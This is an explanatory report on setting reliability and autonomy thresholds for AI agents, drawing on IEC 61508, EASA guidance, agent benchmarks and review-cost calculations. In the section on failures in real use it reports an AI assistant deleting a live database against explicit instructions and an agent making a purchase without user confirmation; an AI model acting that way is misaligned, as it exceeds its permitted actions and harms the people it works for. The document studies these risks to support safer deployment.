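The agent's usage level depends on the rest of the ward. If the safety function is the maximum dose stored in the pump, the agent is outside it. But each wrong setting is a demand on the dose limit, so the agent is at level C, where class III still has no sufficient set of requirements. For level D, the hospital would have to prevent the agent from changing the limit. It also couldn't count on the agent's accuracy, so the limit would have to be reliable enough even if every setting were wrong. At 1,000 settings a day, a limit that misses one mistake in 1,000 would let through one wrong dose every 100 days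 if the agent is right 99% of the time, but one a day if every setting is wrong. To get back to one every 100 days, the limit could miss only one mistake in 100,000, which is the lowest rate that IEC lets anyone claim for a single safety system.

Having a nurse approve each setting may not reduce the risk enough. The technical report warns that human supervision is sometimes insufficient and can even add to the risk. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going slowly, and takes over. The report also has a scale of automation, from full human control to a system that can change its own goals. It calls the level of automation highly relevant to the classification, but the table does not include it.

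### The AI clause in the new IEC 61508

The 2025 draft of Part 1 from IEC adopts the three classes and calls them software technology classes. It treats them as follows:

- The standard applies to class I.
- It applies to class II in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification.
- It does not mention class III among the software it applies to. A note adds that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III.

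The note is easy to misread. A supplier could truthfully advertise a computer as suitable for SIL 3 functions while it runs a class III language model. The claim would cover a burnt-out processor, but not a wrong dose that the model produced while the processor was working.

Under the draft, a company cannot claim that a safety function relying on class III software conforms to the standard, though the draft does not ban such software from a plant. The final wording could change, but IEC still listed the clarification on AI among the edition's main changes when voting closed in November 2026.

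For class II, much depends on TS 22440, which a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing. Part 1 will contain requirements. Developers are meant to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the British proposal notice for Part 2, describes that part as guidance with specific details on machine learning. Part 3 will contain examples. According to Serbia's standards institute, it was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

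If IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 and TS 22440 takes longer, class II software will be within the standard's scope before the additional requirements for it are complete. British developers could then argue for safety from first principles, which the IET guide says they can do where no recognised standard exists. The guide recommends a precautionary approach if there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

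### EASA's AI levels

Aviation has a scale of its own. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024, as guidance for companies that want approval before binding rules exist. It grades AI by how a person and a machine divide the authority to decide and act:

| AI level | Division of authority |
|---|---|
| 1A | The AI augments the person's abilities; the person decides and acts |
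| 1B | The AI helps the person choose a decision or action; the person decides and acts |
| 2A (cooperation) and 2B (collaboration) | The AI can choose and carry out actions; the person oversees everything and can override it at any time |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts without supervision |

In a later summary for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.

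On this scale, the hospital's agent would be at level 1B if it suggested a dose and a nurse entered it. It would be at level 2 if it set the pump while a nurse watched and could stop it, and at level 3B if it worked through the night alone.

EASA also wants developers to replace part of the usual development assurance with "learning assurance". They have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the data are correct and representative, and that the model works on data it was not trained on. They must also define the conditions in which the model will operate, because data can be representative only of a stated set of conditions.

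### How EASA combines autonomy with severity

EASA's concept paper sets objectives for developers according to the AI level and the assurance level, which depends on how bad a failure could be. For aircraft, the assurance levels use the same letters as DO-178C. Each objective applies from a certain AI level upward. It is compulsory at certain assurance levels, and at some of these the developer must meet it with independence.

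For example, an objective that starts at AI level 1B and is compulsory from assurance level C upwards would not apply to a 1A system, however critical. For a 2A system, it would be compulsory at level C but optional at level D. Greater autonomy or severity therefore adds objectives, and greater severity also adds independent checks. Neither sets a maximum failure rate.

EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality, and notes that even a 1A system can be safety-critical. For example, a display that only enhances what the pilot sees could be catastrophic if it showed the runway in the wrong place.

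EASA also limits what it will initially approve:

| How the model learns | Highest assurance level | Worst failure condition |
|---|---|---|
| From labelled examples (supervised learning) | C | Major |
| From unlabelled data (unsupervised learning) | D | Minor |

EASA caps supervised learning because there is little operating experience and developers do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature. EASA intends to revisit the limits as experience grows. Aircraft makers can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for an item because another item backs it up. For now, EASA does not allow this within the AI part of a system, so a maker could not get under the cap by running two networks side by side.

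The concept paper sets the same cap, assurance level C, at every AI level, so it applies equally to an adviser at level 1A and a system at level 2B. EASA does not tighten the severity limit as autonomy rises, although one might expect a harm-weighted threshold for autonomy to do so.

Autonomy can still affect approval indirectly, because the severity class of a failure depends on what the crew can do about it. Consider a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image and sometimes puts it in the wrong place. The classes below are invented, but they follow the usual reasoning:

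| Who flies the landing | Severity of the error | Assurance level | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot who can see the runway and treats the network's answer as advice | Major | C | Yes |
| The network, with a pilot who might take over too late | Hazardous | B | No |
| The network, with nobody watching | Catastrophic | A | No |

The network and its error rate are the same in all three rows. EASA would accept only the first, because removing the pilot makes the same error more severe. This is sensible, but it depends on an honest assessment of how well the pilot will catch the error. A manufacturer that overestimates how quickly pilots notice it, as Boeing did with MCAS, could classify the second row's system as "major" and bring it under the cap.

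If developers can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, EASA expects them to consider an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. They are more likely to need this layer when the AI level is higher or the function is more critical. It can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

### Aviation rules in preparation

The 2024 concept paper covers only levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised learning. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds level 3, including operations with no person present. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. The comment period ended on 12 August 2026.

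In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The agency expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, companies had three months to comment, and the proposal is the first step in the formal rulemaking.

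In its summary for the 2026 conference, EASA states a broader principle that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. EASA applies this to the tools that aviation companies use. For example, an AI tool might read X-ray images of a wing and mark possible cracks. If inspectors independently check every image, the tool may need no formal qualification. If they look only at the images it marks, a crack it misses could stay in the wing, so the tool should be qualified at a level that matches the risk. This comes close to basing assurance on both autonomy and harm, since reliance rises when people stop checking. But EASA gives no numbers for the principle, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

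Manufacturers will also need an agreed method of building such systems. SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have had a joint committee on the subject since 2019. It began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis that explains why companies can't reliably use existing aerospace standards for AI. The committee's main project is a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* sets out the development process at the core of the standard.

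The committee opened the European draft to public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month give June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE has listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The document covers development and assurance, so its role is closer to that of DO-178C than to that of EASA's AI levels. Severity would then presumably enter through an assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment, with no separate grade for autonomy.

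### Road vehicles

Car makers already have a document for AI, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but perceive or decide badly, such as a camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. ISO leaves the hazard analysis to those standards, so a neural network can inherit an automotive safety integrity level from the function it serves. That level already depends on both the severity of the harm and how well the driver can avoid it, so it takes autonomy into account without a separate scale. ISO is much less specific about what the network must achieve at each level, because it considers detailed requirements impossible for such varied and fast-changing technology. Instead, it asks manufacturers to build a safety argument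 for each project. A manufacturer may therefore know that its network has to meet level D but have no agreed list of requirements for doing so.

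## How often and how badly AI agents fail in tests

A developer can measure how a model behaves even without an agreed list of requirements for it. Rabanser and colleagues used categories from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries to measure the behavior of agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newer agents were much more accurate than the older ones but only slightly more reliable.

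### Fifteen models and 191 tasks

The tasks came from two benchmarks, or standard test sets, called GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In tau-bench, a simulated airline customer asks for something like a refund or a different flight, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

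Each agent did each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, introduced faults into a fifth of the tool calls, or changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Where the settings allowed, they switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

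For a single task, the consistency score is

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Two agents that each succeed 80% of the time can therefore have different average scores. If the first always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth, it averages 1. If the second succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, it averages 0.36. A hospital could avoid using the first agent for the drugs it gets wrong, but the second could get any order wrong.

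Consistency was low for every model. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways.

Tool faults and changed data formats hurt most agents' performance only slightly. Rewording the instructions hurt it more, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different search. This is a concern for the hospital, where doctors word their orders differently.

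Recent models, particularly Claude models, are better calibrated, which means that their confidence ratings are closer to their actual success rates. But an agent that rates every task at 90% and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings still don't help a user find the 10% it got wrong. For that, its ratings must be lower on the tasks it gets wrong. Agents improved at this on tau-bench but not on GAIA. Even on tau-bench, for most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence worked no better than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

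An agent that hands unclear orders back to a nurse might therefore be less safe than it sounds. If an agent that gets 1% of orders wrong hands back 5% at random, it still gets 1% of the rest wrong.

### The safety score

To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run and look for broken rules. On tau-bench, the rules covered wrong charges and refunds, changes the customer had not authorised, skipped identity checks, and exceptions made under pressure. The score is

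safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

The severity weight is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts. The newest and most capable models broke the fewest rules, and high-severity violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model.

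This formula has the same form as the older definition of risk as probability times severity, but its severities span only a factor of four. Suppose that a high-severity violation really does 1,000 times as much harm as a low-severity one:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 4%, all low-severity | 1%, all high-severity |
| Safety score | 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 |
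| Harm per 1,000 tasks, in low-severity violations | 40 | 10,000 |

The two agents get the same score, although B does 250 times as much harm. The severity bands used to set the weights make the score an even poorer measure of harm. GPT-4o is told to rate a leak of personal data 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, which the researchers count as medium, so a leak weighs only twice as much as a wrong answer. In aviation, by comparison, the permitted probability of a catastrophic failure condition is a millionth of that for a minor one.

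The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any drop in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. But the safety score is an average over tasks, so it can hide rare disasters too.

Larger weights would make the score more realistic but much noisier. With a weight of 1,000, the score would depend almost entirely on high-severity violations, and an agent that commits one per 1,000 tasks would have an 88% chance of committing none in the 130 tau-bench runs.

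A violation also differs from a dangerous failure. An agent that skips an identity check breaks a rule, but does no harm if the caller is the account holder. An agent can also follow every listed rule and still book a passenger on a flight that arrives too late for the funeral they are traveling to attend. The researchers acknowledge that the judge makes errors too.

### How long a task agents can finish

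The research organisation METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. They run the agent six times on each task and fit a curve to its success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time, because the horizon uses human time to measure a task's difficulty.

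Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour. The following month, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR had corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

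METR was running out of long tasks to test models on, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published results from a set of longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

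The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating the human completion times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in those times would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

A safety engineer would want a 99% horizon or higher, but METR doesn't publish one. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

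### The constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate the missing figure in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal slip in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional 50% horizon, just as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

To find the 99% horizon, set the chance of success to 0.99 and solve for the task length:

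99% horizon = 50% horizon × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 50% horizon ÷ 69

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the model gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.999% | 2 seconds |

So an agent that succeeds at a week's work half the time could be trusted with only about half an hour's work if it had to succeed 99% of the time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take nearly two years to reach today's 50% horizon.

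The model's mechanism is plausible, because a longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong. The model also implies that the ratio between any two horizons is fixed, which fits METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. But three findings count against the model.

One is the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. With a constant hazard, GPT-5's 80% horizon should be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of more than four hours, but the measured value is about one hour. The four-hour figure is calculated from the model's 50% horizon, which is very uncertain.

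A second problem with the model is that GPT-5's success rate varies too much among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had the same hazard per minute, six runs would all have the same result on only 3% to 7% of tasks, rather than two thirds. Most of the variation therefore comes from some tasks having a much higher hazard than others, which would also explain why the 80% horizon is shorter than the model predicts.

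*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, though difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Under a constant-hazard model, in which the chance of failure is the same for each minute of human time, GPT-5 would fail on about 1% of two-minute tasks and 14% of half-hour tasks. If difficulty is really almost flat between those lengths, cutting half-hour jobs into shorter ones may improve reliability much less than this model predicts.

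The choice of curve matters most at high success rates, where there is least evidence. For GPT-5, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, while extending METR's type of curve through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons gives about 30 seconds. Dividing the 50% horizon by 69 is therefore useful for showing that it isn't a safe working length, but the resulting 99% horizon may still be too long.

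Applying these results directly to the hospital would be a mistake. If a nurse takes two minutes to set a pump, the constant-hazard model with a 40-hour horizon gives a fairly good failure rate of about 1 in 1,700. But METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. On more open-ended tasks in the November update, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

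Work inside AI companies also seems harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Research tasks also differ from pump settings, but the comparison shows how much a success rate can change between a benchmark and a workplace.

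Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not give the rate of dangerous failures, because METR counts an agent that gives up the same way as one that deletes the files it was supposed to repair.

### Failures in real use

Rabanser and colleagues also describe several failures of AI systems outside tests. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database, although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, bought something without the user's confirmation. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, and after the airline refused him a refund, a tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

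The researchers believe their tests could have exposed the weaknesses in Replit's and OpenAI's agents before release. For example, rewording the task might have shown that Replit's agent did not always obey the ban on deleting the database. But the testers would have had to think of that ban and of a task in which the agent might break it.

A list of incidents is good evidence that certain kinds of failure can happen, which helps engineers guard against hazards they might not have thought of. But it is poor evidence of how often those failures happen, because the rate also depends on how many tasks the agents did and how many failures nobody noticed or reported.

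### The strictest target that these tests can support

Suppose an agent went through one of the benchmarks without a single dangerous failure. The rule of three gives the highest dangerous failure rate that such a result would leave open at 95% confidence. That limit depends on how much information repeated runs of the same task add:

| Tasks | Runs | Limit if all runs are independent | Limit if repeats add nothing |
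|---|---|---|---|
| 26 from tau-bench | 130 | 2.3% | 11% |
| 165 from GAIA | 825 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 228 from METR, run six times each | 1,368 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

The right figure lies between the last two columns, because agents repeat some failures and not others. The 26 airline tasks therefore can't show that the failure rate is much below 2%, even on the most favourable assumption. The shop's agent, which issues refunds, does the kind of work that tau-bench tests, but a tau-bench result with no failures would not show that the agent meets the shop's limit of 1%.

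Errors in a test can limit how low a failure rate it can measure, sometimes more than the test's size does. If one of the 26 airline tasks still had a wrong answer key, a perfect agent would appear to fail about 4% of them. If the judge wrongly reported a violation in one run out of 50, that agent would appear to break the rules 2% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues compare agents with much stricter targets, but misstate the one for SIL 4. They write that it requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. For a function that acts on demand, the limit is 10⁻⁴, and 10⁻⁵ is the lowest probability that anyone may claim. The error makes SIL 4 look ten times stricter than it is, but doesn't affect the study's results. Even 10⁻⁴ is more than 200 times lower than the lowest failure rate that 130 runs without a failure could demonstrate.

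They offer their scores as a way to compare agents, not as probabilities of failure in service. In classical engineering, a reliability figure needs a definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and they point out that AI agents have none of these yet.

Current benchmarks can therefore support targets of roughly one dangerous failure in ten tasks to one in a hundred, for work that closely resembles the test. This is the SIL 1 range, which would be enough for the email agent. Only the larger benchmarks can support targets slightly into the SIL 2 range, and only under favourable assumptions about repeated runs. No current benchmark can support a target close to the one the hospital needs.

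Rejecting an agent takes much less evidence than approving one. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% would break the rules in five or more of 130 independent runs only about 1% of the time. Five violations on five different tasks would therefore be a good reason for the shop to reject the agent, but 130 clean runs would only justify further testing.

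## Thresholds for AI autonomy that vary with harm

In general, an agent may do a kind of task at a given level of autonomy only if its dangerous failure rate on that task is below a limit that depends on the worst credible harm from a failure. For example, a perfect benchmark run might justify letting an agent draft emails unattended, but not letting it set a dosing pump.

The rate counts only dangerous failures, so stopping to ask for help does not count against an agent. The worst credible harm is harder to define. For a refund, it might be the full amount. For a change to an order database, it might be the loss of a day's orders, but not the collapse of the company in the unlikely event that its backups, insurer and bank all fail at around the same time.

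### Published proposals

Rabanser and colleagues link acceptable reliability to autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They suggest that companies could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot stage. Partnership on AI varies the strength of monitoring with harm, rather than the permitted failure rate.

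Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* that an agent at a given autonomy level is much riskier when it handles payments than when it takes actions that are easy to reverse. He suggests a matrix that matches controls to each combination of autonomy level and capability, as a starting point for discussion.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed scheme for banks. It describes each deployed agent by its autonomy tier, its setting, the actions it may take and the controls around it. Actions fall into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo, from reading a file to moving money and creating other agents. Judged by its actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads files is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer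 for a person to approve with one click. An agent that fails a safety condition gets no profile, however good its average performance. The scheme does not assign failure rates to the action classes.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, do attach numbers to actions. They make software that decides whether an agent may run a command without asking, and they propose these limits:

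| Kind of action | Tolerable failure rate | Approvals in a row before the agent may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, writing documents and tests | 10% | 29 |
| Running ordinary commands | 5% | 59 |
| Changing business logic, merging code | 2% | 149 |
| Deleting data, deploying software, changing access rights | 0% | Never |

The number of approvals comes from the usual calculation for failure-free tests at 95% confidence. It is much stricter than the common practice of trusting an agent after ten approvals, which is consistent with failure rates of up to 25.9%. The limits are only suggestions, and the company's own product applies one threshold to every class.

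The way the software counts approvals weakens the guarantee. A rejection resets the count to zero, but the agent can start again any number of times. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time should have only a 5% chance of passing, but it will get 59 approvals in a row after an average of 392 reviewed actions. One that fails 10% of the time will need an average of about 5,000. The rule therefore only delays a bad agent, unless the operator also limits the number of attempts.

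Reviewers also miss mistakes. Taneja and Weber concede that the approvals show how often the agent fails under review, while the operator needs to know how often it would fail without review. If a reviewer notices only a third of the failures, 59 approvals in a row rule out failure rates above 15% instead of above 5%.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses a simpler division. An agent must pass its safety and authority tests on every repeated run, but needs to pass only about 95% of runs on ordinary tests. Even 100 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

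### A threshold from the cost of review

The cost of supervision offers a way to calculate a limit. Suppose a dangerous failure has probability p and causes a loss L. A review costs C and catches a share r of the failures. The average cost per task is then

without review: pL

with review: C + (1 − r)pL

Dropping the review pays when the first is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

p < C ÷ (rL)

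If a review costs $5 and catches 80% of failures, the limits are:

| Loss from one failure | Highest failure rate at which dropping review pays |
|---|---|
| $50 | 12.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 800,000 |

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for a reviewer who catches every mistake. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a person, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. They tested whether eight language models follow such a rule when making predictions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. They told the models how accurate each prediction was likely to be. Two models tended to act once the accuracy reached about 54%, while four still tended to ask a person at 90%.

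Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. With further training, another small model decided correctly almost every time, but only when it was given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up and decided correctly about 84% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a company that knows its costs can calculate the threshold itself and enforce it outside the model.

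The formula assumes that a review never makes things worse. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a more general version, in which a reviewed item keeps some error rate of its own. Review then pays only if

p > error rate after review + C ÷ L

Suppose tired clerks leave or introduce mistakes in 0.2% of the database changes they review, however good the agent is. If a failure costs $50,000, review is worth its cost only when the agent's failure rate is above 0.21%. An agent that fails once in 1,000 changes (0.1%) would therefore do better without review, even though its failure rate is eight times the limit in the table.

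A worse reviewer also raises the limit. If clerks catch only 20% of mistakes instead of 80%, the limit for a $50,000 loss rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 2,000. The higher limit is correct as a comparison, because a poor review is worth less, but it does not make the remaining risk tolerable. The company may have to improve the review or keep the agent off the task. A company that used the formula alone could loosen its limits by overworking its reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this problem by letting a reviewer's reliability fall as the number of requests grows.

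The share of mistakes that reviewers catch therefore has to be measured. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known mistakes among the requests, counting how many the reviewers find, and setting a maximum workload for each grade of risk. Hsu and colleagues also look at how long reviewers take to approve an action and how often they change or reject it. If the logs show that reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the agent moves up to the next autonomy tier, regardless of the company's policy.

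Mistakes can also spread. An agent might record the wrong price for a product and then use it in a hundred later refunds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to the cost calculation and finds that reviewing only some of the actions can be the best policy. In one of its examples, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review when the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review, but only 8% when the harm is four fifths of that cost.

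### Stricter limits for very large losses

Under the review-cost rule, the allowed failure rate falls to a tenth when the potential loss is ten times as large, so one $5 million loss counts as much as 100,000 losses of $50. That makes sense for a large bank, which can absorb either, but a small company might not survive the $5 million loss.

Suppose such a company lets its agent make ten payments a day without review, and each dangerous failure would cost $5 million. At the break-even failure rate of 1 in 800,000, the company saves about $18,000 a year in review costs but has about a 0.5% chance of going bankrupt each year, compared with about 0.1% with review. The two options cost the same on average, but an owner could reasonably prefer to pay for the reviews.

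One stricter rule divides the permitted failure rate by 100 whenever the loss grows tenfold. Starting from the same limit at $50,000, the two rules give:

| Loss from one failure | Proportional rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80 million |

By the rule of three, an agent must complete 2.4 million tasks without a failure to show that it meets the proportional limit for a $5 million loss, and 240 million to show that it meets the stricter limit. Almost nobody could run 240 million realistic tests, so for large losses the stricter rule amounts to a ban on unattended action. Taneja and Weber impose such a ban explicitly, arguing that an unrecoverable action stays unrecoverable however good the agent's record is.

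A stricter rule is also reasonable when the company saves the $5 but its customers or patients bear the harm. Safety regulators face the same choice when they decide how much extra weight to give accidents that kill many people.

### A grid for one agent

Suppose an online retailer wants one agent to issue refunds, change its order database and pay suppliers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the OECD's four degrees of autonomy. In the first, a person decides and acts on the AI's advice. In the second, a person approves each action, in the third, a person watches and can step in, and in the fourth, no person takes part. The grid includes only the last three, because the agent takes no action in the first.

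At the break-even point in the review-cost calculation, the average loss per task is $5 ÷ 0.8 = $6.25. Say that the retailer accepts this loss for every task, that an approver stops 80% of dangerous failures, and that someone who only watches stops half. The highest permitted failure rates are then:

| Task and worst credible loss | A person approves each action | A person watches and can step in | Nobody takes part |
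|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, $50 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Database change, $50,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Supplier payment, $5 million | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

If the agent has shown a dangerous-failure rate of 1 in 5,000 on all three tasks, it may issue refunds without supervision and change the database while someone watches. It may not make payments, even with approval.

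The amount at stake affects the limit far more than supervision does. Removing the approver makes the limit five times stricter, while moving from refunds to payments makes it 100,000 times stricter. To let an agent with a 1% failure rate make the payments, the retailer would need an approver who missed at most one bad payment in 8,000. By comparison, the doctors who reviewed AI drafts in a simulation missed two out of three errors.

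Reducing the possible loss is usually easier. If the retailer can restore its database from a backup for $500, the limit for unattended changes rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 80. A $1,000 cap on payments raises the unattended limit to 1 in 160. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software security, calls reversibility the most important criterion for autonomy because it "converts an error into a cost". The retailer has to test the backup, though, because a backup that fails to restore leaves the loss at $50,000.

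Severity grades should measure the harm as if nobody intervened, because the grid's columns already account for human supervision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes an agent's autonomy among its criteria for severity, and *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives its highest impact score to agents that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. These scores may work for ranking risks, but using them in the grid would count the lack of supervision twice.

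The grid also uses the worst loss, while the cost formula uses the average. Suppose one bad database change in 100 costs $50,000 and the others cost $100 each. The average loss is about $600, which would allow an unattended failure rate of 1%, about 80 times the grid's limit. Using the worst loss is safer but penalises an agent for minor mistakes. It is better to set separate limits for the $50,000 failures and the $100 failures, as aviation does for its failure conditions. Testers then have to recognise which failures could have cost $50,000, even if they cost nothing in the test.

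### A hundred million tasks

An agent that does 100 million tasks a year and fails once in every 10,000 will fail 10,000 times a year. Those failures cost $500,000 in total if each is a mistaken $50 refund, and $500 million if each destroys $50,000 worth of orders.

Scale does not change the review-cost calculation by itself, because the savings grow as fast as the losses. At $5 each, reviewing 100 million tasks would cost $500 million. But people outside the company may care about the total. If a regulator would tolerate only ten destroyed databases a year, the limit is

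10 failures ÷ 100 million tasks = 1 in 10 million

A second supplier with the same volume would double the total unless the regulator divided the ten failures between them. Aviation has a similar gap because the FAA assesses each type of aircraft separately.

Failures may also happen together. At this volume, the agent does about 11,400 tasks an hour, so an update that made every task fail would use up the year's 10,000 failures in 53 minutes. Ten thousand shops that use the same model would all have the problem at once, so the supplier should release updates to a few customers first and be able to withdraw them quickly.

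Mistaken approvals also increase with scale. Taneja and Weber calculate that a company testing 100 combinations of agent and task at 95% confidence should expect to approve about five that it should have rejected. This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that all 100 are just at the limit.

The count also depends on what the company calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of answers to estimate incidents under three definitions of failure. One model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers to the test prompts. At that rate, 100 million answers would include 6.1 million gibberish answers, which would all count as incidents under the broadest definition. None would count under the strictest, which covers only harmful answers.

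Even a well-supervised agent can create more work than people can handle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) tells companies to convert percentages into an expected number of cases. An agent that does 100,000 tasks a day and hands 5% of them to people produces 5,000 cases. At five minutes each, those cases would take 52 people a full working day.

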